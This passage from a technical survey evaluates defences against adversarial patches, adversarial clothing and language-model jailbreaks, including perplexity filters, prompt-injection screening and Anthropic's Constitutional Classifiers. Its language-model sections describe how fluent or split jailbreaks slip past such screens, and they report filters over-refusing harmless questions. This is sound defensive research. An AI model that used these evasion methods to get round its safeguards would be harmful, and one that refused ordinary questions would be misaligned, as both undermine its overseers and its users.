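Local gradient smoothing measures how sharply brightness changes around each pixel. Naseer and colleagues rescale these gradients to run from 0 to 1, divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and ignore blocks with an average gradient of 0.1 or less. In the remaining blocks they darken each pixel x according to its gradient g:

T(x) = x · (1 − λg).

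They usually set λ to 2.3 and cap λg at 1. With these settings, the brightness of a pixel with a gradient of 0.3 drops from 0.8 to about 0.25, and any pixel with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black.

With this filter, Inception v3 labelled 70.90% of images correctly when the patch covered 2% of the image, and 69.37% when it covered 4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.61% to 71.05%, because sharp details such as fur or lettering also have strong gradients.

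Naseer and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the filter and used the 2% patch. The attacker succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88% against the undefended classifier. The researchers acknowledged that all such defences protect less as the patch gets larger.

### Looking for content that does not belong

Noise is a poor clue if the attacker makes her patch look like a dog or a flower. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, look instead for signs that a region came from somewhere else. Their first measurement is mutual information, which indicates how much one window reveals about its neighbour:

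I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

H(A, B) is the entropy of the pairs formed by pixels at the same position in the two windows. Suppose both windows have half their pixels at 100 and half at 101. If the pixels in each pair always match, the mutual information I is 1 bit. If they match only by chance, it is 0. Jing and colleagues expect a patch to have low mutual information with its surroundings because it reveals little about them.

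In small windows, even unrelated noise can get a high value. Two unrelated 16-pixel windows of noise, each with 16 different values, form 16 different pairs, so the formula gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 bits, the highest possible result. This may be why the published equations keep the regions with the highest values, even though the argument predicts low values for patches. In that case, the measurement behaves much like entropy. Larger windows or fewer brightness levels would reduce the effect.

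For its second measurement, PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and records how much each pixel changes. A region changes least when the new setting is close to the one it was last compressed at, so a patch pasted in from another file can stand out.

PAD averages the two maps, marks roughly the highest-scoring fifth of the image and removes isolated dots. It then uses Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, to find exact boundaries. Finally, it blacks out every outlined region that is more than half marked. None of these steps requires training on patches.

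Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, averaged an AP of about 65% with no defence, 68% with Jedi and 84% with PAD across six natural-looking patches. On APRICOT, a set of photographs of real scenes with printed patches, PAD cut the attack success rate to 2.27%.

Jing and colleagues note that the compression clue is weaker for printed patches, because the camera captures and compresses the patch along with the scene. Tests that paste patches into image files may therefore overstate how well PAD works on printed ones, though the APRICOT result suggests that it still works on them. The main experiments used existing patches that were not designed to evade PAD.

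Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks. They found that informed attackers could substantially bypass existing defences, although those based on universal properties of patches, or on complex or randomised models, held up relatively well. They also found that average precision (AP) for the attacked object indicates a defence's performance better than the defence's accuracy in locating patches does.

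### One set of clothes against nine defences

An attacker can also print the pattern across a whole outfit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, made a shirt and trousers to hide the wearer from Faster R-CNN. They filmed two actors turning in a circle and counted a frame as a success for the attack if the detector drew no box around the person that was both confident and accurate enough.

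Of the nine defences, five altered the input, two filtered the detector's activations, one was adversarial training and one added a trained frame to the image. The researchers designed the clothes to fool the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one, and one protected by Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which caps unusually large activations. They therefore tested the other seven defences against a pattern that was not designed to defeat them.

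| Defence | What it does | Informed attacker? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on small perturbations | Yes | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Looks for windows with high entropy and strong gradients | No | 69.53% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | No | 81.25% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Suppresses strong gradients | No | 82.81% |
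| Jedi | Locates and inpaints high-entropy regions | No | 87.50% |
| APE | Clips unusual activations in suspicious regions | No | 94.53% |
| SAC | Uses a trained network to outline and remove patches | No | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a trained network to locate patches | No | 96.09% |
| FNC | Caps large activations everywhere | Yes | 98.44% |

The abstract gives the attack's success rate without a defence as 96.06%. The attack succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against the undefended detector, both here and for three other sets of clothes, so these two defences probably found nothing to remove. When the actors faced the camera, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

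Adversarial training did best but still failed in almost two thirds of the frames. Clothes designed only against the undefended detector had fooled the adversarially trained detector in 5.47% of frames, but clothes designed against the trained detector fooled it in 76.56%. Its training had covered only changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, so it had never encountered anything like these clothes. Two actors are a small sample, but the failures are too frequent to be explained by the choice of actors.

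### When the pattern covers the object

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also varied the size of an ordinary square patch. At the usual size, FNC kept AP above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide, FNC gave no significant benefit against an informed attacker. FNC doesn't search for a small region, so this result suggests that a larger patch helps the attacker by giving them control over more of the image.

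Screens that do search for a small region are also limited because they need contrast between the pattern and its surroundings. Jedi adjusts its threshold to the current image, so a pattern that fills much of the image can probably raise the threshold. Its autoencoder was also trained to complete patches, not shirts and trousers. PAD, which was not among the nine defences, marks only about a fifth of the image. If a single garment fills half of a close-up, PAD can mark at most about 40% of the garment, below the 50% it needs to black it out.

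Even if a defence locates an adversarial pattern exactly, removing it may not restore detection. Removing a sticker from a stop sign leaves most of the sign visible, but removing a shirt and trousers leaves only a head, hands and feet, which may be too little for the detector to find the person. If so, comparing the detector's output before and after removal would not reveal the attack, because it would find nobody in either image. A screen could still flag the abnormal region itself, but it might also flag ordinary clothes with bold patterns.

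### Wavelets and adversarial training

Six months after the clothing study, several of the same researchers proposed a defence designed for both clothing and patches in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The defence uses wavelets, which measure variation at several scales and, unlike Fourier magnitudes, record where it occurs.

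Their method splits a greyscale image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes three differences:

- left to right: (b + d − a − c) / 2
- top to bottom: (c + d − a − b) / 2
- diagonal: (a + d − b − c) / 2

The block's score is the square root of the sum of their squares. A block of gentle shading, with 0.5 and 0.6 in both rows, scores 0.1. A chessboard block, with 0.2 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.2 in the bottom, scores 0.6.

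The method averages each score with those of the neighbouring blocks and marks the area if the result exceeds 0.17. It then replaces each block with a single value, (a + b + c + d) / 2, and repeats the process to find coarser patterns. It doubles the threshold each time because the replacement doubles the values. Finally, it blurs the marked areas.

Blurring coarse patterns can erase a small, distant person. The method therefore runs the detector on the original image and on three versions that include progressively coarser scales, then merges the boxes. This raises processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

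An informed attacker can keep her pattern's contrast below the threshold, so Zhang, Chang and colleagues combine the wavelet screen with an adversarially trained detector, which resists small changes. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet score of the change is at most 2ε at the first scale, 4ε at the second, and so on. From this they conclude that a pattern with low wavelet scores must change the pixels only slightly.

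The proof does not support that conclusion. Replacing a plain white shirt with a plain black one changes every pixel as much as possible, yet the wavelet score inside the shirt stays at zero. The combination may work well in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that adversarial training covers everything the wavelets miss.

These are the AP results for Faster R-CNN on simulated clothing, with attackers who knew the defence:

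| Defence | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| Wavelet screen | 15.86% | 4.71% |
| Adversarial training | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| Gradient smoothing and adversarial training | 44.63% | 44.10% |
| Wavelet screen and adversarial training | 70.08% | 54.64% |

The wavelet combination clearly improves on the older defences, but the wavelet screen alone gives little protection against clothing. The combination's advantage also depends on the detector. With another detector, YOLOv8, it reached 53.07% on camouflage, below the 60.42% reached by gradient smoothing and adversarial training.

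On videos of real clothing, the wavelet combination scored 100% for both patterns. However, the makers had designed the clothes to fool an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored 99.01% and 100%. The videos therefore provide almost no evidence of what the wavelets add.

Jedi's results show how misleading such tests can be. Without adversarial training, it scored 80.36% and 92.85% on the same videos but 2.30% and 0.70% on simulated clothing designed to evade it. Part of the gap may come from the difference between real and simulated clothes. Gradient smoothing did worse than no defence against an ordinary patch when the attacker knew about the defence, with an AP of 24.76% compared with 36.99%.

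### PatchCleanser and what its proof covers

*PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence for image classifiers that doesn't try to recognise a patch. It covers different parts of the image with masks and compares the labels. The defender first chooses the largest patch she wants to protect against, then makes a set of masks such that at least one completely hides any patch of that size, wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the minimum mask width as

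m = p + s − 1.

In a row of 12 pixels, masks spaced 2 pixels apart must be 4 pixels wide to ensure that one of them fully covers any patch of up to 3 pixels. The masks cover pixels 1–4, 3–6, 5–8, 7–10 and 9–12. For example, a patch on pixels 4–6 lies entirely under the second mask.

In the first round, PatchCleanser applies one mask at a time and accepts the label if all the masked copies get the same one. If some copies get a different label from the majority, it adds each mask in turn to each of those copies. It accepts a minority label only if a copy keeps that label under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label.

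The guarantee applies to images whose clean versions the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, at least one first-round mask hides the patch, and that copy gets the right label. If all the copies agree, their label must therefore be right. If a copy with a wrong label is in the minority, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label, so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong one. If the copy with the hidden patch is in the minority, its label stays the same under every second mask because the patch is already hidden.

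This guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like, wherever it is, and however much the attacker knows about the defence. PAD and the entropy, gradient and wavelet screens offer no such guarantee. But the proof covers only patches up to the chosen size, and only images that pass the test with pairs of masks. The test requires the true label, so an operator cannot use it to confirm that a new image is covered. The share of test images that pass is the certified robust accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack. For ImageNet and a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, *PatchCleanser* reports a certified accuracy of 62.1% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

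*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, chooses the number of masks according to the computing power available. Using fewer masks weakens the guarantee because each mask has to be larger. For a 32-pixel-wide patch on a 224-pixel-wide image, each mask hides about a third of the image in a 2 by 2 grid and about 8% in a 6 by 6 grid. When Tarchoun and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with 2 by 2 masks, its certified accuracy was 4.87%. With 6 by 6 masks, its measured accuracy under attack was 64.00%, about the same as Jedi's, but it took about ten times as long.

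Adversarial clothing falls outside the guarantee if it is larger than the chosen patch size. Masks large enough to cover it would also hide most of the person, and few images would then pass the test. When the conditions for this kind of guarantee do not hold, the defence can make detection worse. ObjectSeeker, which offers a similar guarantee for object detectors, needs at least one partial view of the image that contains no patch pixels, and this is hard to find when several people carry patches. In Jing and colleagues' experiments with one natural-looking patch design, the AP of the YOLOv3 detector was 64.93% without a defence and 29.28% with ObjectSeeker.

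## Screening text before it reaches a language model

A patch screen looks for a region that doesn't fit the rest of the picture. The closest equivalent for text looks for words that don't fit the words before them. Language models make this easy to measure because they give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" a high probability and a stray bracket a very low one.

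Most of the attacks in this section are jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot give an answer that its developer has forbidden.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ],

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities, taking the t-th root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same number. Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, the fourth root of that is about 0.354, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.8 equally likely tokens. If each of the four tokens has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100.

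A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A trained model measures the perplexity, but the filter still counts as data feature analysis because it scores a property of the text itself. As with images, the defender can set the threshold from clean inputs alone, and *DecipherGuard* (2025) gives 1% as an acceptable false alarm rate. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so the defender has to set a new threshold whenever the measuring model changes.

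A whole-prompt filter computes one perplexity for the entire text, which can hide a short strange passage. For example, a prompt might have 90 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, and 10 strange ones, each with a probability of 0.001. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 4 and the strange part 1,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 7. A windowed filter splits the text into short pieces and flags the prompt if any piece is above the threshold. In this example, a 10-token window that lines up with the strange part scores 1,000.

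A harmless email containing a parcel-tracking code could produce the same numbers. Windows make the filter more sensitive to any short stretch of unusual text, whether or not an attacker put it there.

### The first tests, in 2023

Perplexity filters became popular in response to one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model comply. These strings usually look like gibberish, with fragments of words, code and punctuation.

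Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and collected 79 human-written jailbreaks. They used GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, to compare the perplexity of these prompts with that of about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The lowest-scoring GCG prompts still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from, so Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as real attacks.

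Some ordinary prompts had perplexity scores ten times as high as the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are longer because they contain a full request plus the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

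The reported F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, giving more weight to the first. The published scores imply that the classifier raised about one false alarm on roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, while a plain perplexity threshold of 400 raised roughly 250, or about 1%. Both rates may be higher in a real service, because two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single dataset.

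*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters on five chatbots, with each chatbot computing the perplexity itself. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, while the whole-prompt filter missed about 1% of them on one chatbot and none on the others. These detection rates include attacks that would have failed even without a filter. Without one, GCG succeeded 96% of the time on one chatbot but 4% of the time on another.

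The false alarm rates were much worse than in Alon and Kamfonas's test:

| Filter | Clean prompts flagged, average | Lowest and highest of the five chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 6.3% | 2.7% and 11.1% |
| Windows of 10 tokens | 8.9% | 2.5% and 16.2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how Jain and colleagues set the threshold. They used the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in plain English, and counted false alarms on a more varied set of ordinary instructions. They concluded that a filter blocking about one in ten harmless requests would be unacceptable on its own.

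### Tests since 2025

More recent tests confirm that perplexity is good at finding gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used it on "fingerprints", secret queries that let a developer check whether someone else is running a copy of its model. One fingerprinting method produces unnatural strings, and perplexity scores from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, separated 128 of them almost perfectly from real chatbot queries.

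Google had more mixed results with its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide harmful instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, rather than in the user's request. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. But the filter may add almost no computation, because the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

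Attack text can be more predictable than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents written to spoil the answers of systems that look up information before replying. On one collection of general questions, the clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), while the adversarial ones averaged 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). Using perplexity to tell them apart gave an AUC of 54.8%, barely better than guessing. The AUC was 76.0% on a second collection. On a third, FiQA, a normal filter, which flags unpredictable text, missed every attack. A filter that flagged unusually predictable text would not have helped there, because it would have removed the most reliable clean documents.

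Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them already public, on six open-weight models with a windowed perplexity filter in front of them. They ran every prompt on each model at five filter thresholds, producing 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, and 346 were successful jailbreaks. The prompts had not been adapted to the filter, so the attackers did not need to know about it.

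The average attack success rate was slightly lower with the filter (11.5%) than without it (13.3%). The perplexity rule can't explain the drop if it flagged nothing. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records and may have caused the drop, or it may be due to chance. A small drop in successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that a text screen works, unless the screen flagged the attacks that stopped working.

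### Abnormal form and harmful intent

Perplexity measures whether the form of a text is abnormal, and a harmful request can have a normal form. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold so that every plain harmful request in AdvBench would pass. They used the filter to catch strange strings added to requests, and relied on the chatbot to refuse the requests themselves.

Examples in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) show that perplexity is a poor measure of changes in meaning. GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to about 237, while misspelling it as "goodd" preserves the meaning and raises the perplexity to about 1,045. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000, close to the best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's test, would flag only the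 misspelled sentence.

All three scores are far above those in the made-up example because the sentences are short. The model has almost no context when it predicts the first few words, and one unlikely token has a large effect on an average over four or five tokens.

The model's training data also affects what counts as abnormal. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, found GPT-2 less reliable on multilingual text because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English. A filter built on such a model could wrongly flag text in less common languages more often than text in English, even if its average false alarm rate looked acceptable. The defender would need to measure false alarms separately for each language users write in.

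Researchers have refined these measurements of form. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens in the context of their neighbours, which could show a defender which part of a prompt is suspicious. *Broken-Token* (2025) measures the average number of characters per token. Common words usually get a token of their own, whereas scrambled or encoded text breaks into many short tokens, which lowers the average. Both methods could improve the detection of strange text, but neither can detect a harmful request written in fluent language.

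Transforming the text has a similar limit, because a good paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. Pratap and colleagues also tested Semantic Smoothing, which paraphrases or summarises a prompt in several ways and takes a majority vote over the results. It resembles feature squeezing, except that it keeps the meaning and discards the exact wording. The fluent jailbreaks succeeded 16.0% of the time with this defence, compared with 13.3% without any defence.

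Another defence in the same study, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt. With this defence, the success rate of attacks on one model, Phi-4, rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise made it harder for the model to recognise what it should refuse. That is plausible, but the increase could be partly luck, because it was the largest difference among 30 comparisons and they did not correct for making so many.

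### Classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests

Developers can try to detect harmful intent directly by training a classifier, often itself a language model, on examples of harmful and harmless requests. The classifier can flag a fluent request for help with a weapon and pass a page of untidy code.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) uses both approaches to protect AI-generated rankings from manipulated descriptions. A language model checks for manipulative persuasion, and a windowed perplexity filter checks for strange strings, which the language model can miss because they contain no persuasion.

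The best-documented trained screen is Constitutional Classifiers, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the "constitution" is a written description of which content is harmful and which is allowed. Anthropic used it to generate artificial training examples, then trained one classifier to screen prompts before they reach the model and another to check the model's output as it appears. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

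Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*. The 95% in that title includes the 14% of prompts that Claude resisted without any classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many forbidden questions.

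*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers had found attacks in which the prompt and the answer looked harmless when read separately. The new system therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

This meant the system needed more compute, so its developers added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations Claude already produces. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combines both scores for those exchanges.

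Anthropic paid people to attack each version. The table counts an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

| System | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
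| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a cheap first check | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. If the previous generation in this table added about 24% to the computing needed to run Claude, as the 2025 system did, the final version adds less than 1%. The final version also refuses only about 50 in every 100,000 requests, whereas Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter would flag about 6,300 if it flagged real requests at the same rate as test prompts. But most of the drop from the 0.38% refusal rate reported in 2025 had already happened in the previous generation as tested here, and the final version refuses slightly more requests than the two versions before it.

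The table makes the evidence on attacks look stronger than it is. The final version's figure comes from a single serious attack found in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, the attackers would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different Claude models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version that answered all eight questions in enough detail, which is encouraging but does not prove that none exists.

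In recent evaluations, informed attackers got past text filters, including trained ones, with enough effort. Anthropic writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

An outside company could no longer put the final version in front of a rented model, because the probe needs Claude's activations and the system keeps checking while Claude writes its answer. A perplexity filter needs only the prompt and any small language model.

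Trained classifiers also raise false alarms, but for a different reason. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model's safety filters responded to the question "What is protein?" by transferring the user to a less capable model. The question is ordinary English, but its subject is close to areas of biology that Anthropic restricts. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that an immunologist set off the filters with standard cancer terminology.

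Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions would trigger such a transfer. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate above, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 filters also cover cybersecurity. Still, the figure suggests that a low false alarm rate for one model and set of topics may not hold when the developer widens the restrictions. The rate for biologists could also be far higher than the average for all users.

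Anthropic has since added a check that runs after Claude has answered. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude assesses the conversation and flags possible harm for later review, without blocking anything. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed do not lower it.

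## What the screens catch and what they miss

Most detection rates so far come from the researchers who designed the screen and chose the images, models and attacks to test it on. Aldahdooh and colleagues instead tested eight detectors on the same attacked images. Their comparison is several years old, but it covers more than 20 attacks on each dataset (counting different strengths of the same attack separately), enough to show how much a detection rate depends on the attack.

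### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one classifier each for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, and attacked it without taking the detectors into account, as an uninformed attacker would. The table gives averages over the white-box attacks, with the detection rate first and the false alarm rate second:

| Detector | What it examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
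|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 18 statistics of the pixels | 77.2% / 0% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 54.2% / 0.5% | 44.8% / 21.9% |
| Feature squeezing | The model's answers before and after squeezing | 94.6% / 5.3% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 35.1% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
| MagNet | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the image | 78.7% / 0.2% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| LID | How neighbouring activations are spread | 76.1% / 1.2% | 67.1% / 10.0% | 58.5% / 10.8% | 45.9% / 8.1% |
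| KD+BU | Density of activations and the model's uncertainty | 53.0% / 2.3% | 46.3% / 3.9% | 48.7% / 8.6% | 30.6% / 1.9% |
| DNR | Activations from a few layers | 67.2% / 10.0% | 27.2% / 10.0% | 34.5% / 10.0% | Not tested |
| SFAD | Activations from a few layers and confidence | 90.0% / 10.8% | 51.7% / 10.9% | 49.8% / 11.0% | 35.5% / 16.4% |
| NIC | Activations from every layer | 99.8% / 10.1% | 78.7% / 10.1% | 85.7% / 10.0% | 100% / 10.1% |

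Every detector did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. NIC caught the most attacks on every dataset but flagged about one clean image in ten. On Tiny-ImageNet, MagNet caught 1.2% of the attacks and flagged 0.9% of clean images, so it was hardly better than flagging images at random.

The detectors were not tested on equal terms. LID and KD+BU were trained on examples of the same attack they were tested on, which a real defender rarely has. The detector based on natural scene statistics was trained only on PGD images. MagNet used only its reconstruction error, without comparing the classifier's answers or repairing inputs. On CIFAR-10, its threshold also produced fewer false alarms than the 5% target, so a looser threshold would have caught more adversarial inputs.

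NIC detected 100% of the images from each of the 21 attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, but missed more than half of the weakest FGSM images on CIFAR-10. The Tiny-ImageNet result is hard to believe. The attacked images in that test may have differed from the clean ones in some way other than the perturbation.

### Why the results differ between attacks

The averages hide most of the variation. These are the detection rates for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with pixel limits on the 0 to 255 scale:

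| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Natural scene statistics | Feature squeezing | MagNet | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 8 | 87.6% | 29.3% | 0.7% | 53.0% |
| FGSM, limit 32 | 99.7% | 32.8% | 100% | 94.2% |
| PGD, L∞ limit 8 | 57.1% | 8.2% | 0.6% | 94.4% |
| PGD, L∞ limit 16 | 93.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| PGD, L2 limit 0.25 | 7.4% | 73.6% | 0.6% | 30.5% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 47.1% | 78.2% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
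| HopSkipJump (black-box) | 21.4% | 84.2% | 0.6% | 88.3% |
| *False alarm rate* | *6.6%* | *5.1%* | *0.8%* | *0.1–16.8%* |

Pixel statistics mainly detect large perturbations. If an attacker spreads an L2 distance of 0.25 evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each changes by only about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. That leaves little to measure, but the attack still cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 14%. The kind of change also matters. On MNIST, the same statistics caught every L∞-limited PGD image but only 0.01% of the JSMA images.

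Feature squeezing shows nearly the opposite pattern. It flagged 0.2% of the stronger PGD images and 5.1% of the clean ones, so by this test the attacked images looked more normal than the clean ones. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which can give the wrong label such a large lead that squeezing does not remove it.

MagNet detects 3.1% of FGSM inputs with a perturbation limit of 16 and 100% with a limit of 32. The reconstruction error presumably crosses the detection threshold between those limits.

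The comparison also includes attackers who cannot see the classifier and attack a substitute instead. On CIFAR-10, LID's detection rate for PGD with a limit of 8 fell from 94.4% to 2.8%, while the rate for natural scene statistics fell only from 57.1% to 51.4%. A likely reason is that an image made to fool another network disturbs the protected network's activations differently but leaves much the same traces in the pixels. This is an advantage of measuring the input, because attackers without access to the model have to use a substitute.

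### Comparisons since 2025

More recent tests have not shown any one detector to be clearly best. *KoALA* (2025) compared its own detector with feature squeezing and MagNet on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet classifier and an L∞ limit of 2/255. Feature squeezing caught few FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images, and MagNet caught few PGD images. The Carlini-Wagner result is surprising because Xu and colleagues' best feature-squeezing detector for CIFAR-10 had caught all the successful L2 Carlini-Wagner images. A detector that does well with one model and attack setting can evidently do poorly with another, much as FeatureLens was less accurate against an unfamiliar attack.

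*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) is more favourable to input screens. It states that two image-only Fourier detectors, one using magnitude and the other phase, generally outperformed LID and Mahalanobis distance. That can't hold everywhere, because the phase detector was barely better than guessing in Harder and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests.

Detection also depends on the attack in models that read both pictures and text. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares four attacks. Feature squeezing detected two of them, FATA and CAA, about equally well, but a Mahalanobis detector was worse at catching FATA than CAA. FATA is designed to preserve the image's meaning, so it moves the features less. The feature squeezing score in this test used the correct answers to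 the questions, which a deployed screen would not have.

### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a screen with a high detection rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its screen has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The screen catches 95 attacks, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which is 49,995 false alarms. Of the 50,090 alarms in total, 95, or about 0.2%, are real.

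The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a],

where π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. When π is tiny, nearly everything depends on a. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% catches five more attacks but leaves the share of real alarms at about 0.2%. Halving the false alarm rate doubles the share to about 0.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the screen could flag only about one clean input in 10,500, a rate of roughly 0.0095%. None of the eight detectors comes near that on CIFAR-10.

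The formula also changes how the detectors compare. If 100 in every 1,000,000 images were adversarial and the CIFAR-10 averages applied, NIC would catch about 79 attacks and raise about 100,800 false alarms. MagNet would catch only 10 attacks and raise about 7,700 false alarms, but a larger share of its alarms would be real. Which is better depends on the consequences of an alarm and of a missed attack.

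The same screen can be much more useful where attacks are common. If one input in ten is adversarial and the screen has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 68% of the alarms are real. An operator who doesn't know how often attackers target her service can't estimate what share of her alarms are real.

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. Using the same rate makes papers easier to compare, but a 1% rate still means about 10,000 false alarms per 1,000,000 clean inputs.

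### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

The attackers in the eight-detector comparison did nothing to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner had already tested what happens when they do. They took ten detectors from seven papers and tried their own attack on each, first unaltered and then redesigned around the detector. Distortion here means the average L2 distance between the clean image and the attacked one, compared with an attack on the unprotected model:

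| Detector | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | MNIST: catches 98.5%. CIFAR-10: 70% with 40% false alarms | MNIST: always succeeds, with 10% more distortion |
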